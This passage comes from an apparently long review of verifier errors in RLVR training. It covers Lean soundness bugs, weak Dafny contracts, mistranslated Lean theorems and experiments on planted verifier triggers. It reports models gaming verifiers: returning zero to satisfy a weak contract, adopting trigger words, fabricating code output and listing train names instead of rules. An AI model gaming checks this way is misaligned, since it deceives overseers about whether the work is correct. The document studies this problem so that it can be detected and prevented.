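independent ones. Nine judges are worth two when $\rho$ is about 0.44. A likely reason for such a correlation is that the models learned from similar text and like the same kinds of answer. Gupta and Joshi report that cleverer ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between Kohli's panel and independent judges, though another method did better in a different study.

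### Proof assistants

Proof assistants come closest to a verifier that never makes mistakes, but the kernel that checks their proofs is still a program and can have bugs. The most serious kind is a *soundness bug*, which lets the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so such a bug could in principle let the kernel accept a "proof" of anything.

Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean's release notes (2026), this bug could be a problem only if a malicious program ran in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The bug did not affect people who used comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs.

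The second bug attracted much more attention because of the Collatz conjecture, a famous unsolved problem about a procedure that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 6, the procedure gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the conjecture. Lean accepted it, and so did nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language (Machine Logic, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). But the disproof was invalid because it relied on Lean's kernel omitting a necessary check.

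skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* excerpts the developers' account of how both checkers went wrong. Nanoda did not have the kernel's bug, but the version that accepted the proof was a week old and had a different bug, which had been fixed by then. The proof exploited both bugs. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July, and the developers published a fix an hour later. When they released the repaired version that day, they acknowledged that comparator alone had not been enough protection this time.

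Lean's August notes list five confirmed soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five could get past comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker. In September, Lean announced fixes for three more, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found with the company's internal models.

None of this shows how often Lean accepts invalid proofs. The September bugs required deliberately constructed input, and Lean's developers say they don't matter to people who check only their own ordinary work. The false-acceptance rate for such work is probably tiny. A model trained on the kernel's verdicts is a less trustworthy source of proofs, because training favours whatever the kernel accepts, valid or not.

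Lean can also fail to accept a valid proof because it runs out of resources. Until August, the kernel's limit on deeply nested proofs depended on the machine, so the same proof could pass on one machine and fail on another. The limit is now the same on every machine, and users can raise it.

The main defence against soundness bugs is to recheck a proof with an independent kernel. The Lean project argued in a June presentation that disagreement between kernels exposes bugs that neither would catch alone. The project runs a public arena where anyone can submit a checker. Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress* especially requests tests that a checker should reject.

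This defence works only if the kernels fail in different ways. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* describes lean4lean as "not really an independent implementation", because its author based it directly on the official kernel. It shared the bug behind the Collatz disproof, which the current version of nanoda would have rejected. In September, nanoda accepted one of the false proofs because of a bug that Lean's developers believe lean4lean did not have. If they are right, anyone who required up-to-date versions of all three checkers to agree would have rejected both proofs. Machine Logic notes that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have also had soundness bugs, so the same precaution makes sense for them.

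### When the model changes

Researchers usually measure an error rate on a fixed collection of outputs, and the rate is an average over that collection. Suppose a share $w_k$ of correct outputs have form $k$, and the verifier rejects a share $f_k$ of those. The overall false-rejection rate is

$$f = \sum_k w_k f_k.$$

The plain-expression version of Math-Verify rejected half of Xin's rewrites that changed only spacing or punctuation. If 10% of a model's correct answers had such variations, and the verifier accepted all the others, its false-rejection rate would be 5%. If the model's style changed so that 90% had them, the same verifier's rate would be 45%.

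False acceptances can change in the same way. Zhou and colleagues studied judges that had no answer key. Gupta and Joshi report that the share of wrong answers one judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger, probably because a strong model's mistakes are harder to tell from correct work. Judges also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter, so the rate of false rejections depends on the choice of problems too.

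It is less clear how much this happens during training when the verifier has an answer key or a test suite. Gupta and Joshi treat it as a hypothesis because the best evidence comes from judges without a key and from experiments that didn't train the models. Zhang found that the weak MBPP tests did not let through more wrong programs over 800 training steps. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, the share of problems with at least one false rejection rose to about half, but this share was cumulative, so it could not fall.

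Developers watching a training run may not notice a change in the false-acceptance rate. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during reinforcement learning is generally not enough to detect which accepted outputs are wrong. A wrong output that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so finding it requires a separate check of correctness.

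Auditing a verifier before training can still predict a good deal about the outcome if the audit covers every possible case. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models applied a written policy, and an exact verifier could judge all 124,416 possible situations. An outdated version of the policy with one rule missing gave the wrong decision in 10.1% of them. An audit of several flawed verifiers, without running any model, predicted how training with each would turn out. Most tasks have no exact verifier to audit against, and developers who had one would normally train with it instead.

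## What happens when a correct verifier enforces the wrong specification?

A correct verifier can still fill a dataset with useless programs if the specification requires too little. In the sorting example, the specification "the output is in order" admitted a program that always returned an empty list. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, describes a model that learned to write programs like that during training.

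### A program that returns zero

Tan used reinforcement learning to teach an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to write verified programs in Dafny. The tasks came from Vericoding, a benchmark for verified programming, and were originally exercises in a collection called APPS. Each task included an English description, a formal contract, sometimes a few helper functions, and a method with an empty body for the model to fill in. Tan trained the model on 618 tasks and kept 265 for validation.

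The model wrote eight programs per task. A program received a reward of 1 if it compiled and Dafny verified it, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. It also received 0 if it altered the contract's conditions or used certain commands that skip the proof, which were the most obvious ways to cheat.

The average reward on the validation tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 in 430 training steps. To find out where the gain came from, Tan read the programs that the training software had logged at each checkpoint for five of the validation tasks. The programs that verified were often very short. The contract for one of the five tasks, Cowbell Packing, had only one postcondition, `ensures result >= 0`.

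The postcondition only requires that the result isn't negative, and contains nothing about packing or cowbells. The one-line body `result := 0;` satisfies it for every valid input, so Dafny correctly verified that program, and the training algorithm gave it full reward.

Another task, Farm-area, had a contract that gave the answer away. It defined a helper function,

$$\text{RemainingFarmArea}(a,b) = ab - a - b + 1,$$

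and required the result to equal the value of that function. The model could earn full reward by calling the function and returning what it produced.

Tan calls both cases *specification hacking*, but they are different. The Cowbell program is wrong for any input whose answer isn't zero. The farm program always gives the right area, which is enough for someone who only wants the area, but it is a poor training example because the model learns to copy a name from the prompt instead of working out a formula. This kind of leak is also hard to avoid, because when the whole task is a short calculation, an exact specification of the result is nearly the same as the solution.

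Five tasks out of 265 are enough to show that these problems occur, but too few to estimate how often. Tan describes the inspection as diagnostic, not exhaustive, and nobody knows how much of the rise to 0.581 came from weak or leaky contracts.

The 58.1% in Tan's abstract is an average reward, not a pass rate, because programs that only compiled got partial credit. If a share $v$ of the programs verified and a share $b$ only compiled, the average reward was $v + 0.1b$. Since $v + b$ can't exceed 1, a reward of 0.581 means that between 53.4% and 58.1% of the programs verified. The difference between the reward and the pass rate is small here but becomes important when rewards are low.

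### Removing the weak contracts

To remedy this, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 rate all 2,334 Dafny tasks in Vericoding from 0 to 3 on difficulty, how well the contract matched the English description, and how much of the solution the contract revealed. Tan kept 1,149 tasks, including only 196 of the 677 from APPS but 50 of the 62 from a set about arithmetic on very large numbers.

The share of tasks removed isn't a defect rate, because the filter also dropped tasks whose contracts were fine but which were too easy. Some defects probably remain, because Tan deliberately allowed a little leakage and a language model rated whether each contract meant the same as a paragraph of English, a judgement that language models often get wrong.

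Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the cleaned tasks raised its validation reward from 0.003 to 0.247, but the reward fell to 0.097 by the end. A model would score 0.1 if all its programs compiled but none passed verification, so the final reward could reflect any pass rate from zero to 9.7%.

Tan's explanation is that good contracts make rewards rarer. Tan trained with GRPO, which learns nothing from a task when every attempt gets the same reward. If each attempt verifies with probability $p$, a group of $K$ attempts contains both successes and failures with probability

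$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

With eight attempts, this is 99% when $p$ is 50% but only 15% when $p$ is 2%. A contract such as `result >= 0` is easy to satisfy by accident, so it gives a weak model something to learn from early, but what the model learns is worthless. Developers who clean up their specifications should therefore expect slower progress at first. Tan suggests starting with faithful tasks that the model already solves some of the time and gradually moving to harder ones.

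In a later run, Tan switched to a 30-billion-parameter model and gave it up to four tries at each task, showing it Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of validation tasks it solved within four tries rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Tan's abstract describes the improvement as "from 9.7% to 31.1%", but 9.7% is the smaller model's final reward for a single try. The two runs differ in model, reward and number of tries, and Tan says the comparison can't isolate the effect of the error messages. The messages don't seem to have helped much with repairs. Among the logged validation attempts, 90 ended in a verified program, and in 87 of those the first try worked. After a failure, the model often replaced its code with almost nothing.

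### Impossible theorems and easy ones

Formal mathematics has the same problem when a language model mistranslates a theorem into Lean. The effect on a dataset depends on whether the mistake makes the Lean statement impossible or easy to prove.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematicians learning Lean, gives a good example of a mistake that makes a theorem impossible. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is at least 3. The post shows a short Lean definition that, in ordinary notation, amounts to

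$$\text{for all } a, b, c, n \in \mathbb{N}:\quad n \ge 3 \;\Rightarrow\; a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

This statement looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. Lean accepts the definition, but no proof of the statement can pass. A pipeline that keeps only accepted proofs would therefore waste some computing time and leave the problem out of the dataset, but it wouldn't add a bad example.

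Mistakes that make a theorem easy are worse. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, start from the sentence "every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum". A faithful version for a function $f$ on a non-empty compact set $K$ is

$$\exists x \in K\;\; \forall y \in K:\; f(y) \le f(x),$$

which means that one point $x$ has a value at least as large as every other. If the translator swaps the first two parts, the statement becomes

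$$\forall y \in K\;\; \exists x \in K:\; f(y) \le f(x).$$

Now $x$ can depend on $y$, so choosing $x = y$ proves the statement in one step, whether or not $f$ is continuous. The verifier accepts the proof, and the dataset gains a "proof" of an important theorem that contains none of the theorem's content.

The same example shows why translating literally isn't enough. The English sentence omits the condition that $K$ is non-empty because mathematicians take it for granted. A translation that also omits it is false, since a function on the empty set has no maximum.

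Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, found further ways a theorem can become easier. One exercise asked for a proof of an inequality and for the cases where equality holds, but the Lean version contained only the inequality. In CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, an early version of one problem had contradictory assumptions, which made the theorem vacuously true. A prover could therefore prove it without doing any combinatorics.

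If developers keep everything that passes, tasks with easy specifications become overrepresented in the dataset, as easy problems do. Suppose 5% of the tasks have trivial specifications that the model always satisfies, and it solves the rest 10% of the time. The trivial tasks then supply $0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.10)$, or about 34%, of the accepted examples. Capping the number of examples per task reduces this share. Such tasks eventually stop contributing to GRPO updates, but only after the model has learned to exploit their specifications.

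### How often do statements drift?

Ammanamanchi and colleagues checked five well-known collections of Lean problems, in 13 versions with about 10,000 problems in total. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 warnings. Many concern Lean's arithmetic conventions, under which dividing by zero gives zero, as does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers. A formula that assumes ordinary subtraction can therefore change meaning without causing an error. Most warnings only mark places where this might happen, but in 398 cases the checkers proved the defect, for example by finding a counterexample to the theorem.

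These 398 cases would affect about 4% of the problems if no problem had more than one, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn against reading the counts as error rates, because several of the 13 versions are copies or subsets of each other. The checkers also can't detect a well-behaved theorem that differs from the one in the textbook. Tests on corrected subsets showed that the defects had raised some provers' scores and lowered others, as one would expect from a mixture of easy and impossible theorems.

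Even experts can find it hard to tell whether a difference matters. In one of the paper's examples, the Lean version of a textbook exercise about linear maps omits the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional. The Lean version is still true, because the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions if one accepts the axiom of choice, as Lean's mathematical library does. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, however, say the theorem needs the condition.

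New translations by language models have had much higher error rates. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela et al., 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on 227 statements from university textbooks. The agent could search Lean's library and retry after error messages. Its translations compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two language-model judges agreed that the translation was faithful for only 57.7%. Three human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but failed with the judges, and confirmed that 54 were wrong. At least 27% of the translations that compiled therefore stated the wrong theorem.

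*LEAN-GAP* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with 1,966 exercises from a graduate algebra textbook. GPT-5 wrote well-formed code for 44.1% of them in a single attempt. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used the same model but could retry after errors, and reached 95.5%. A language-model judge rated 45.1% of GPT-5's files and 51.2% of Codex's files as faithful. Retrying therefore more than doubled the share of exercises with well-formed code but raised the share of files judged faithful by only six points. The share judged vacuous rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Nobody has calibrated this judge against experts, so the comparison between systems is more reliable than the percentages themselves.

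The likely reason is that error messages only help with problems Lean can detect. An agent that can't get a condition to compile can clear the error by deleting the condition or replacing it with something simpler. Zhang and colleagues gave the GPT-5.2 agent different combinations of tools and found that feedback from Lean produced most of the gain in well-formed translations, but nearly half of this gain consisted of translations that the judges rejected. Bakšys and colleagues found that repeated error correction also weakened contracts in Dafny.

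Newer models seem to be far better at this. Zhang and colleagues gave the same statements to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, with one attempt each and no tools. GPT-5.2, the judge, accepted translations of 83% of the statements from each model, compared with 21% from its own single attempts. It rejected 54 of the newer models' well-formed translations, but Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed those and found real translation errors in only four. Opus was reviewing some of its own work, and nobody reviewed the accepted translations. In human audits of two older systems, about 4% of accepted translations were wrong. Even so, the error rate on textbook mathematics has probably fallen from more than a quarter to a few per cent. Datasets built with earlier models still contain those models' mistakes.

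A Lean file can also be correct and leave out the theorem that matters. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by a model, 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of the 290 doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main theorems, but anyone who used "comes with Lean code that compiles" as a label for "the main result is proved" would mislabel about 13% of the 290 papers.

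### Rewarding specifications that rule things out

Verification can't detect a weak contract, because a weak contract is easier to verify than a strong one. To train models to write better contracts, developers need a score that goes up when a contract excludes more wrong behaviour.

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates such a score by altering a program's outputs. The model gets a finished Dafny program without its specification and has to write the specification. Before training, a second language model suggests inputs for the program, and running the program on them gives the real outputs. The second model then proposes plausible wrong outputs for the same inputs. As in ATLAS's completeness check, a good specification should reject all of these.

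For example, suppose a program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 if the list is empty. Huang and colleagues list four altered results:

| Input | Real output | Altered output |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 14 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 100 |
| 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 | 5 | 3 |
| empty list | −1 | 99 |

If a specification covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element, it rejects only the 3. If it also requires the result to be one of the elements, it rejects 14 and 100 too. To reject 99, it must specify what happens with an empty list.

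A specification gets up to half the reward for being readable, compiling and verifying. The other half is proportional to the share of altered outputs it rejects, but only if the program verifies. The two specifications above would therefore score 0.625 and 0.875. Vacuous conditions such as `ensures true` score zero, as does any attempt to change the program.

The requirement to verify first matters because a specification can reject every wrong output by rejecting nearly everything, including the right ones. When Huang and colleagues removed the requirement for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its specifications rejected more altered outputs (29.4% instead of 22.2%), but fewer of the specifications verified than before reinforcement learning.

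Re:Form, an earlier system, tested the strength of specifications differently. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the model earns the last part of its reward if Dafny can prove that its new specification implies a reference specification from the dataset, which makes the new one at least as strong as the reference. They trained one model with a version of this method and another with their own, both starting from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and tested them on 232 programs from outside the training set. The table gives the results with eight attempts per program.

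| Training | Verified | Altered outputs rejected | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.2% | 21.4% | 6.5% |
| Re:Form's reward | 14.2% | 20.0% | 7.8% |
| SpecRL's reward | 16.8% | 27.0% | 9.1% |

SpecRL has an advantage in the middle column because its reward measures the same thing. But it also did better in the last column, the test that Re:Form's reward uses, so the improvement looks real, though it is modest. Huang and colleagues report gains of 50% in verification and 26% in rejected outputs, but these are relative to low starting points, and the trained model still failed to verify five out of six programs.

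One example shows what goes wrong when the reference specification is weak. A method searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference says that if the method returns true, a matching item exists, but it places no condition on returning false, so a method that always returned false would satisfy it. The model trained with Re:Form's reward wrote a specification that added a condition for only the first item in the list. That specification was stronger than the reference, so it earned full reward, although it rejected only five of the eight altered outputs. SpecRL's reward would have increased with each additional altered output the specification rejected.

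SpecRL can't detect errors in the program, because it treats the program's outputs as correct by definition. If the search method skipped the last item in the list, the perfect specification would state that it skips the last item. Huang and colleagues say that their measure is relative to the program and doesn't recover an intention that isn't in the code. However, if someone had a correct program for the task, the same test would expose the Cowbell contract's weakness. Changing an answer from 7 to 8 leaves it non-negative, so the contract would accept the altered output. Building about 58,000 of these tests for 5,000 programs cost around $250.

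### Comparing theorems with a reference

In mathematics, checking that a translation is logically equivalent to a trusted reference can let a wrong translation through. Two statements are logically equivalent if each implies the other, so any two theorems that Lean can prove are equivalent, even unrelated ones such as "5 is a prime number" and "the square root of 2 is irrational". To prove that the first implies the second, a prover can ignore the first and prove the second directly. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) points out that stronger provers make the problem worse, because they can find direct proofs for more pairs of unrelated statements.

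Mohammad and Sheikh's method seems to have this weakness too. A language model lists facts that should follow from the English theorem and facts that should not, and Lean tries to derive each one from the translation. But the theorem about maxima and its trivial variant are both provable, so in Lean the same facts follow from each. Only the 30-second limit on each proof search can separate them. Mohammad and Sheikh report that their method reduced the share of unfaithful translations from 19.4% to 10.3% when it chose among four candidates. That result needs confirmation, partly because some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. For instance, the detection rate given for type-checking in the abstract appears in the results table under a different method.

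SemantEq avoids the difficulty by limiting how one statement may turn into the other. A proof may rearrange the logic, rewrite a phrase using an equation or an "if and only if" from Lean's library, change variables, or weaken the statement in a few fixed ways, and it must work in both directions. It may not prove the target from scratch. A search program that follows these rules recognised 65.6% of the equivalent pairs in a test set of 1,303 and accepted no pair that was not equivalent. When a language model wrote the proofs and software checked each step, the method recognised 81% of a set of 407 equivalent pairs and accepted none of the 104 non-equivalent pairs. Under two of the four prompts, the model had found proofs in both directions for about two in five of those non-equivalent pairs, and the software rejected them.

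Even an evaluator this strict will pass a translation that copies a mistake from its reference. Most problems that developers want to translate have no reference, since a trusted Lean version would make the translation unnecessary.

### Starting from the requirements

*Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates specifications from the English description instead of from a program or a reference. Its system, VeriSpecGen, uses a language model to split the description into short requirements that can each be tested with examples. For the task "find the most frequent element in a list", the requirements are that the list isn't empty, that no element occurs more often than the result, and that a particular rule settles ties.

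The model then writes tests for each requirement. Some tests pair an input with its correct output, some pair an input with a wrong output, and some contain an input the specification should forbid. A reference program supplies the correct outputs, and the system records which requirement each test belongs to. Next, the model writes a Lean specification, ideally with a separate clause for each requirement, and Lean tries to prove or disprove that the specification handles each test correctly.

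Suppose the specification accepts 2 as the answer for the list [1, 2], although the rule for ties makes the answer 1. The failed test covers the tie requirement, so the model repairs only that clause. This restriction is sensible because general error correction often weakens a specification. Once all the tests pass, the model generates new tests intended to break the specification, and the process repeats if one does.

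With Claude Opus 4.5, the system scored 86.6% on the specification-writing part of the VERINA benchmark. Across the models Ye and colleagues tried, it beat the benchmark's own baselines by up to 31.8 points. They also ran it with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a large set of programming problems and turned the records of those runs, including the failed specifications and their repairs, into about 344,000 training examples. Two smaller models trained on these examples gained 15.6 and 18.2 points at writing specifications and also got better at writing the code.

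Language models still make several of the important decisions. One writes the list of requirements, and another reviews it. If both overlook a requirement, no test will cover it unless later attempts to break the specification expose the gap. A model sometimes writes the reference program too, and a judge decides the tests that Lean can't settle. But the method does produce a list that a person can check, since three requirements in English take a minute to read and need no knowledge of Lean. With the Cowbell contract, a reader would have noticed at once that its only postcondition had nothing to do with packing.

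### What people still have to read

For mathematics, reading the English isn't enough, because a Lean theorem's meaning depends on the definitions it uses. Lee and colleagues have two people check every statement they release, its preparer and a reviewer. They found this by far the slowest part of the work, even for standard graduate material, and have finished 430 of the 1,966 exercises. Some exercises also have the same problem as the farm task. One asks for the order of each element in a small group, but GPT-5's formal version listed all the answers and left only the proof to be done.

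Research mathematics takes much more reading. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To understand its statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that AI systems wrote. The list includes exceptional cases called the sporadic groups, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked their definitions carefully.

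The post argues that the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. That is reasonable for a theorem of this kind, because a mistake in the definition of one sporadic group would probably make the list wrong and the theorem false, and then no proof would pass. The argument is much weaker for mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove, such as the swapped quantifiers in the theorem about maxima, because we would expect a proof to succeed despite them.

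## When do models learn to exploit a verifier, and does the habit spread?

Tan's Dafny model learned to return zero because a weak contract gave full reward for it. Other verifiers do much less harm even though they make far more mistakes. The harm depends mostly on whether a model can learn to trigger the mistakes. Mistakes it can't learn to trigger act like random noise, for which the theory is fairly simple.

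### Random mistakes

Suppose a verifier accepts a share $r_+$ of wrong outputs and rejects a share $r_-$ of correct ones, and its mistakes are otherwise random. Accepted outputs get a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, and the model solves the problem with probability $a$. GRPO compares each output's reward with the group average. If $J = 1 - r_+ - r_-$, then on average

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{group average} &= a(1-r_-) + (1-a)\,r_+ = r_+ + aJ,\\
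\text{correct output minus average} &= (1-r_-) - (r_+ + aJ) = J(1-a),\\
\text{wrong output minus average} &= r_+ - (r_+ + aJ) = -Ja.
\end{aligned}$$

A perfect verifier would give $1-a$ and $-a$, so the verifier's mistakes multiply the learning signal by $J$. If $r_+ = 0.1$ and $r_- = 0.3$, then $J = 0.6$. On a problem the model solves half the time, a correct output then scores 0.3 above the average and a wrong one 0.3 below, instead of 0.5 above and below.

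GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the verifier's mistakes change too. After this division, the gap between correct and wrong outputs on that problem is 61% of what it would be with a perfect verifier. The figure is 39% on a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 28% on one it solves 95% of the time, so these mistakes slow learning most on problems the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

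If $J = 0$, correct and wrong outputs earn the same reward on average, as they would if the verifier accepted outputs at random, so training favours neither. If $J$ is negative, wrong outputs earn more, and training makes the model worse. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed an idealised version of GRPO and concluded that any positive $J$ eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier, only more slowly.

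They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping some verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt. After training, it solved 20.8% with clean verdicts, 18.6% with $J = 0.7$, 13.4% with $J = 0$, and 0.16% with $J = -0.1$. These results fit the predicted direction of learning, but the runs stopped after two passes through the data, so they don't show whether the models trained on noisy verdicts would have caught up. The prediction also assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, the model settles at a compromise between the reward and its starting behaviour, and more noise leaves it closer to where it started.

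The type of mistake also mattered. At $J = 0.3$, the model reached 16.0% when all mistakes were false rejections and 14.6% when all were false acceptances. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly the last errors disappear late in training, but that part of their theory predicts the opposite, favouring a verifier with no false rejections. The standard deviation of the rewards explains the result better. On a problem the model solves 13% of the time, the gap in average reward between correct and wrong outputs, divided by that standard deviation, is about 1.5 with only false rejections and 0.7 with only false acceptances.

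Some models don't behave as the theory predicts. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 30% of questions, although $J$ was still 0.4. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse with random rewards.

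Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped Qwen. One explanation is that it had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. A gain on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a noisy verifier is good enough.

### Mistakes that a model can trigger

The formula for $J$ treats $r_+$ as fixed, but training can raise it. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output, but the only wrong outputs it accepts are those containing a certain phrase. If 1% of the model's wrong outputs contain the phrase at the start, then $r_+ = 0.01$ and $J = 0.99$, which is nearly perfect. But a wrong output with the phrase gets the same reward as a correct one, so training reinforces both. The phrase is probably easier to learn than the correct answers because it is the same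 for every problem. As more wrong outputs contain it, $r_+$ rises towards 1 and $J$ falls towards 0.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random mistakes with mistakes of this kind. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 because a program can check the answers exactly. They planted one type of mistake at a time in the verifier. Except for the first, each row of the table gives the accuracy of a separate training run, measured on new problems with one attempt each.

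| Verifier's mistake | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects a common way of formatting formulas | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
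| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Qwen scored about three points lower when the verifier randomly accepted half of all wrong answers. When the verifier accepted every output that contained "python", Qwen ended up with almost no correct answers, far below where it started. OLMo finished 13.5 points lower when the verifier randomly rejected half its correct answers, so Egashira and colleagues' description of random mistakes as mostly a delay fits Qwen better than OLMo.

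The two trigger words had such different effects because models learned different habits along with them. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. But once nearly every output passes, the rewards differ too little for GRPO to keep improving accuracy. Models rewarded for "python" wrote code they couldn't run and made up its output. For the sum above, one model gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

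To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's *conditional advantage*. For a trigger $t$, let $S_t$ be the outputs that contain it, and let $A^*(y)$ be the advantage of output $y$ when a perfect verifier supplies the rewards. Then

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y).$$

A positive conditional advantage means that outputs with the trigger are better than average. They trained OLMo with dozens of three-word triggers and found that the trigger's initial frequency also mattered. The phrases "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage, about −0.13. The model initially used "reason step by" in 12.8% of its outputs, and after training with that trigger it repeated the prompt and earned a reward of only 0.02 for correct answers. It initially used "let me verify" in 5.9% of its outputs, and after training with that trigger it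 no longer used the phrase and earned 0.89 for correct answers. Correct answers were apparently common enough for the model to learn them before it learned the rarer phrase.

A trigger also has to work reliably for models to learn to exploit it. When the verifier accepted "python" outputs only half the time, the models didn't learn the exploit, and training was close to normal. At 80%, learning was much slower, and Qwen began to collapse but then recovered. Gupta and Joshi attribute the result at 50% to a low conditional advantage, but that quantity depends on true correctness, not on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that a wrong answer with the trigger earns 0.5 on average while a correct answer earns 1, so training favours correct answers.

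The initial false-acceptance rate therefore predicts little. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer. This halved the accepted range and lowered the initial error rate, but the result was worse, probably because training now pushed the model to guess too high or too low. False rejections did less damage, even when they were extremely common. When the verifier rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic still improved.

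The planted mistakes are simpler than most real ones, and all these experiments used one kind of arithmetic. Still, the pattern held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, and it also appears with some ordinary verifiers. Gupta and Joshi report that in the AdvJudge-Zero experiments, which used a language-model judge as the verifier, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty outputs. Whether a model finds a weakness can therefore depend on chance.

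Other weaknesses seem hard to exploit. In Zhang's experiment, the weak MBPP tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The wrong programs that passed may have had too little in common for the model to learn a general trick.

Occasionally using a better verifier helps, but it may not remove the habit. Egashira and colleagues switched to a perfect verifier on one training step in ten, which mostly fixed the runs that had stopped improving. Preventing the "python" collapse required a perfect verifier on every second step. In most cases the models still produced the trigger, but alongside correct work. Moya and colleagues propose adding feedback from audits that check whether outputs are really correct. They show that this can make accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely if the feedback is strong enough to outweigh the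 verifier's reward.

### A list instead of a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied a verifier whose weakness came from the specification, not from planted errors. Each task described several trains, labeled each one eastbound or westbound, and asked for a short rule that explained the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The verifier checked only whether the answer gave each listed train the right label. A model could pass by naming the eastbound trains one by one, even though such a list can't be used to classify a new train.

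Helff and colleagues detect this by renaming the trains and cars while keeping their properties. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails, so an answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one is a shortcut.

On the 250 hardest tasks, GPT-5 nano gave a shortcut 184 times and a working rule about 3% of the time. GPT-5 gave one shortcut on those tasks. Across all 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 mini gave no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Some shortcuts looked like rules but named specific cars, which a person could easily miss.

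GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral models gave no shortcuts. Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained with RLVR, but this comparison is weak evidence for that. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it trained its models, so the researchers had to presume which ones had this training. Two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR also gave no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had more of the same training, gave 13.

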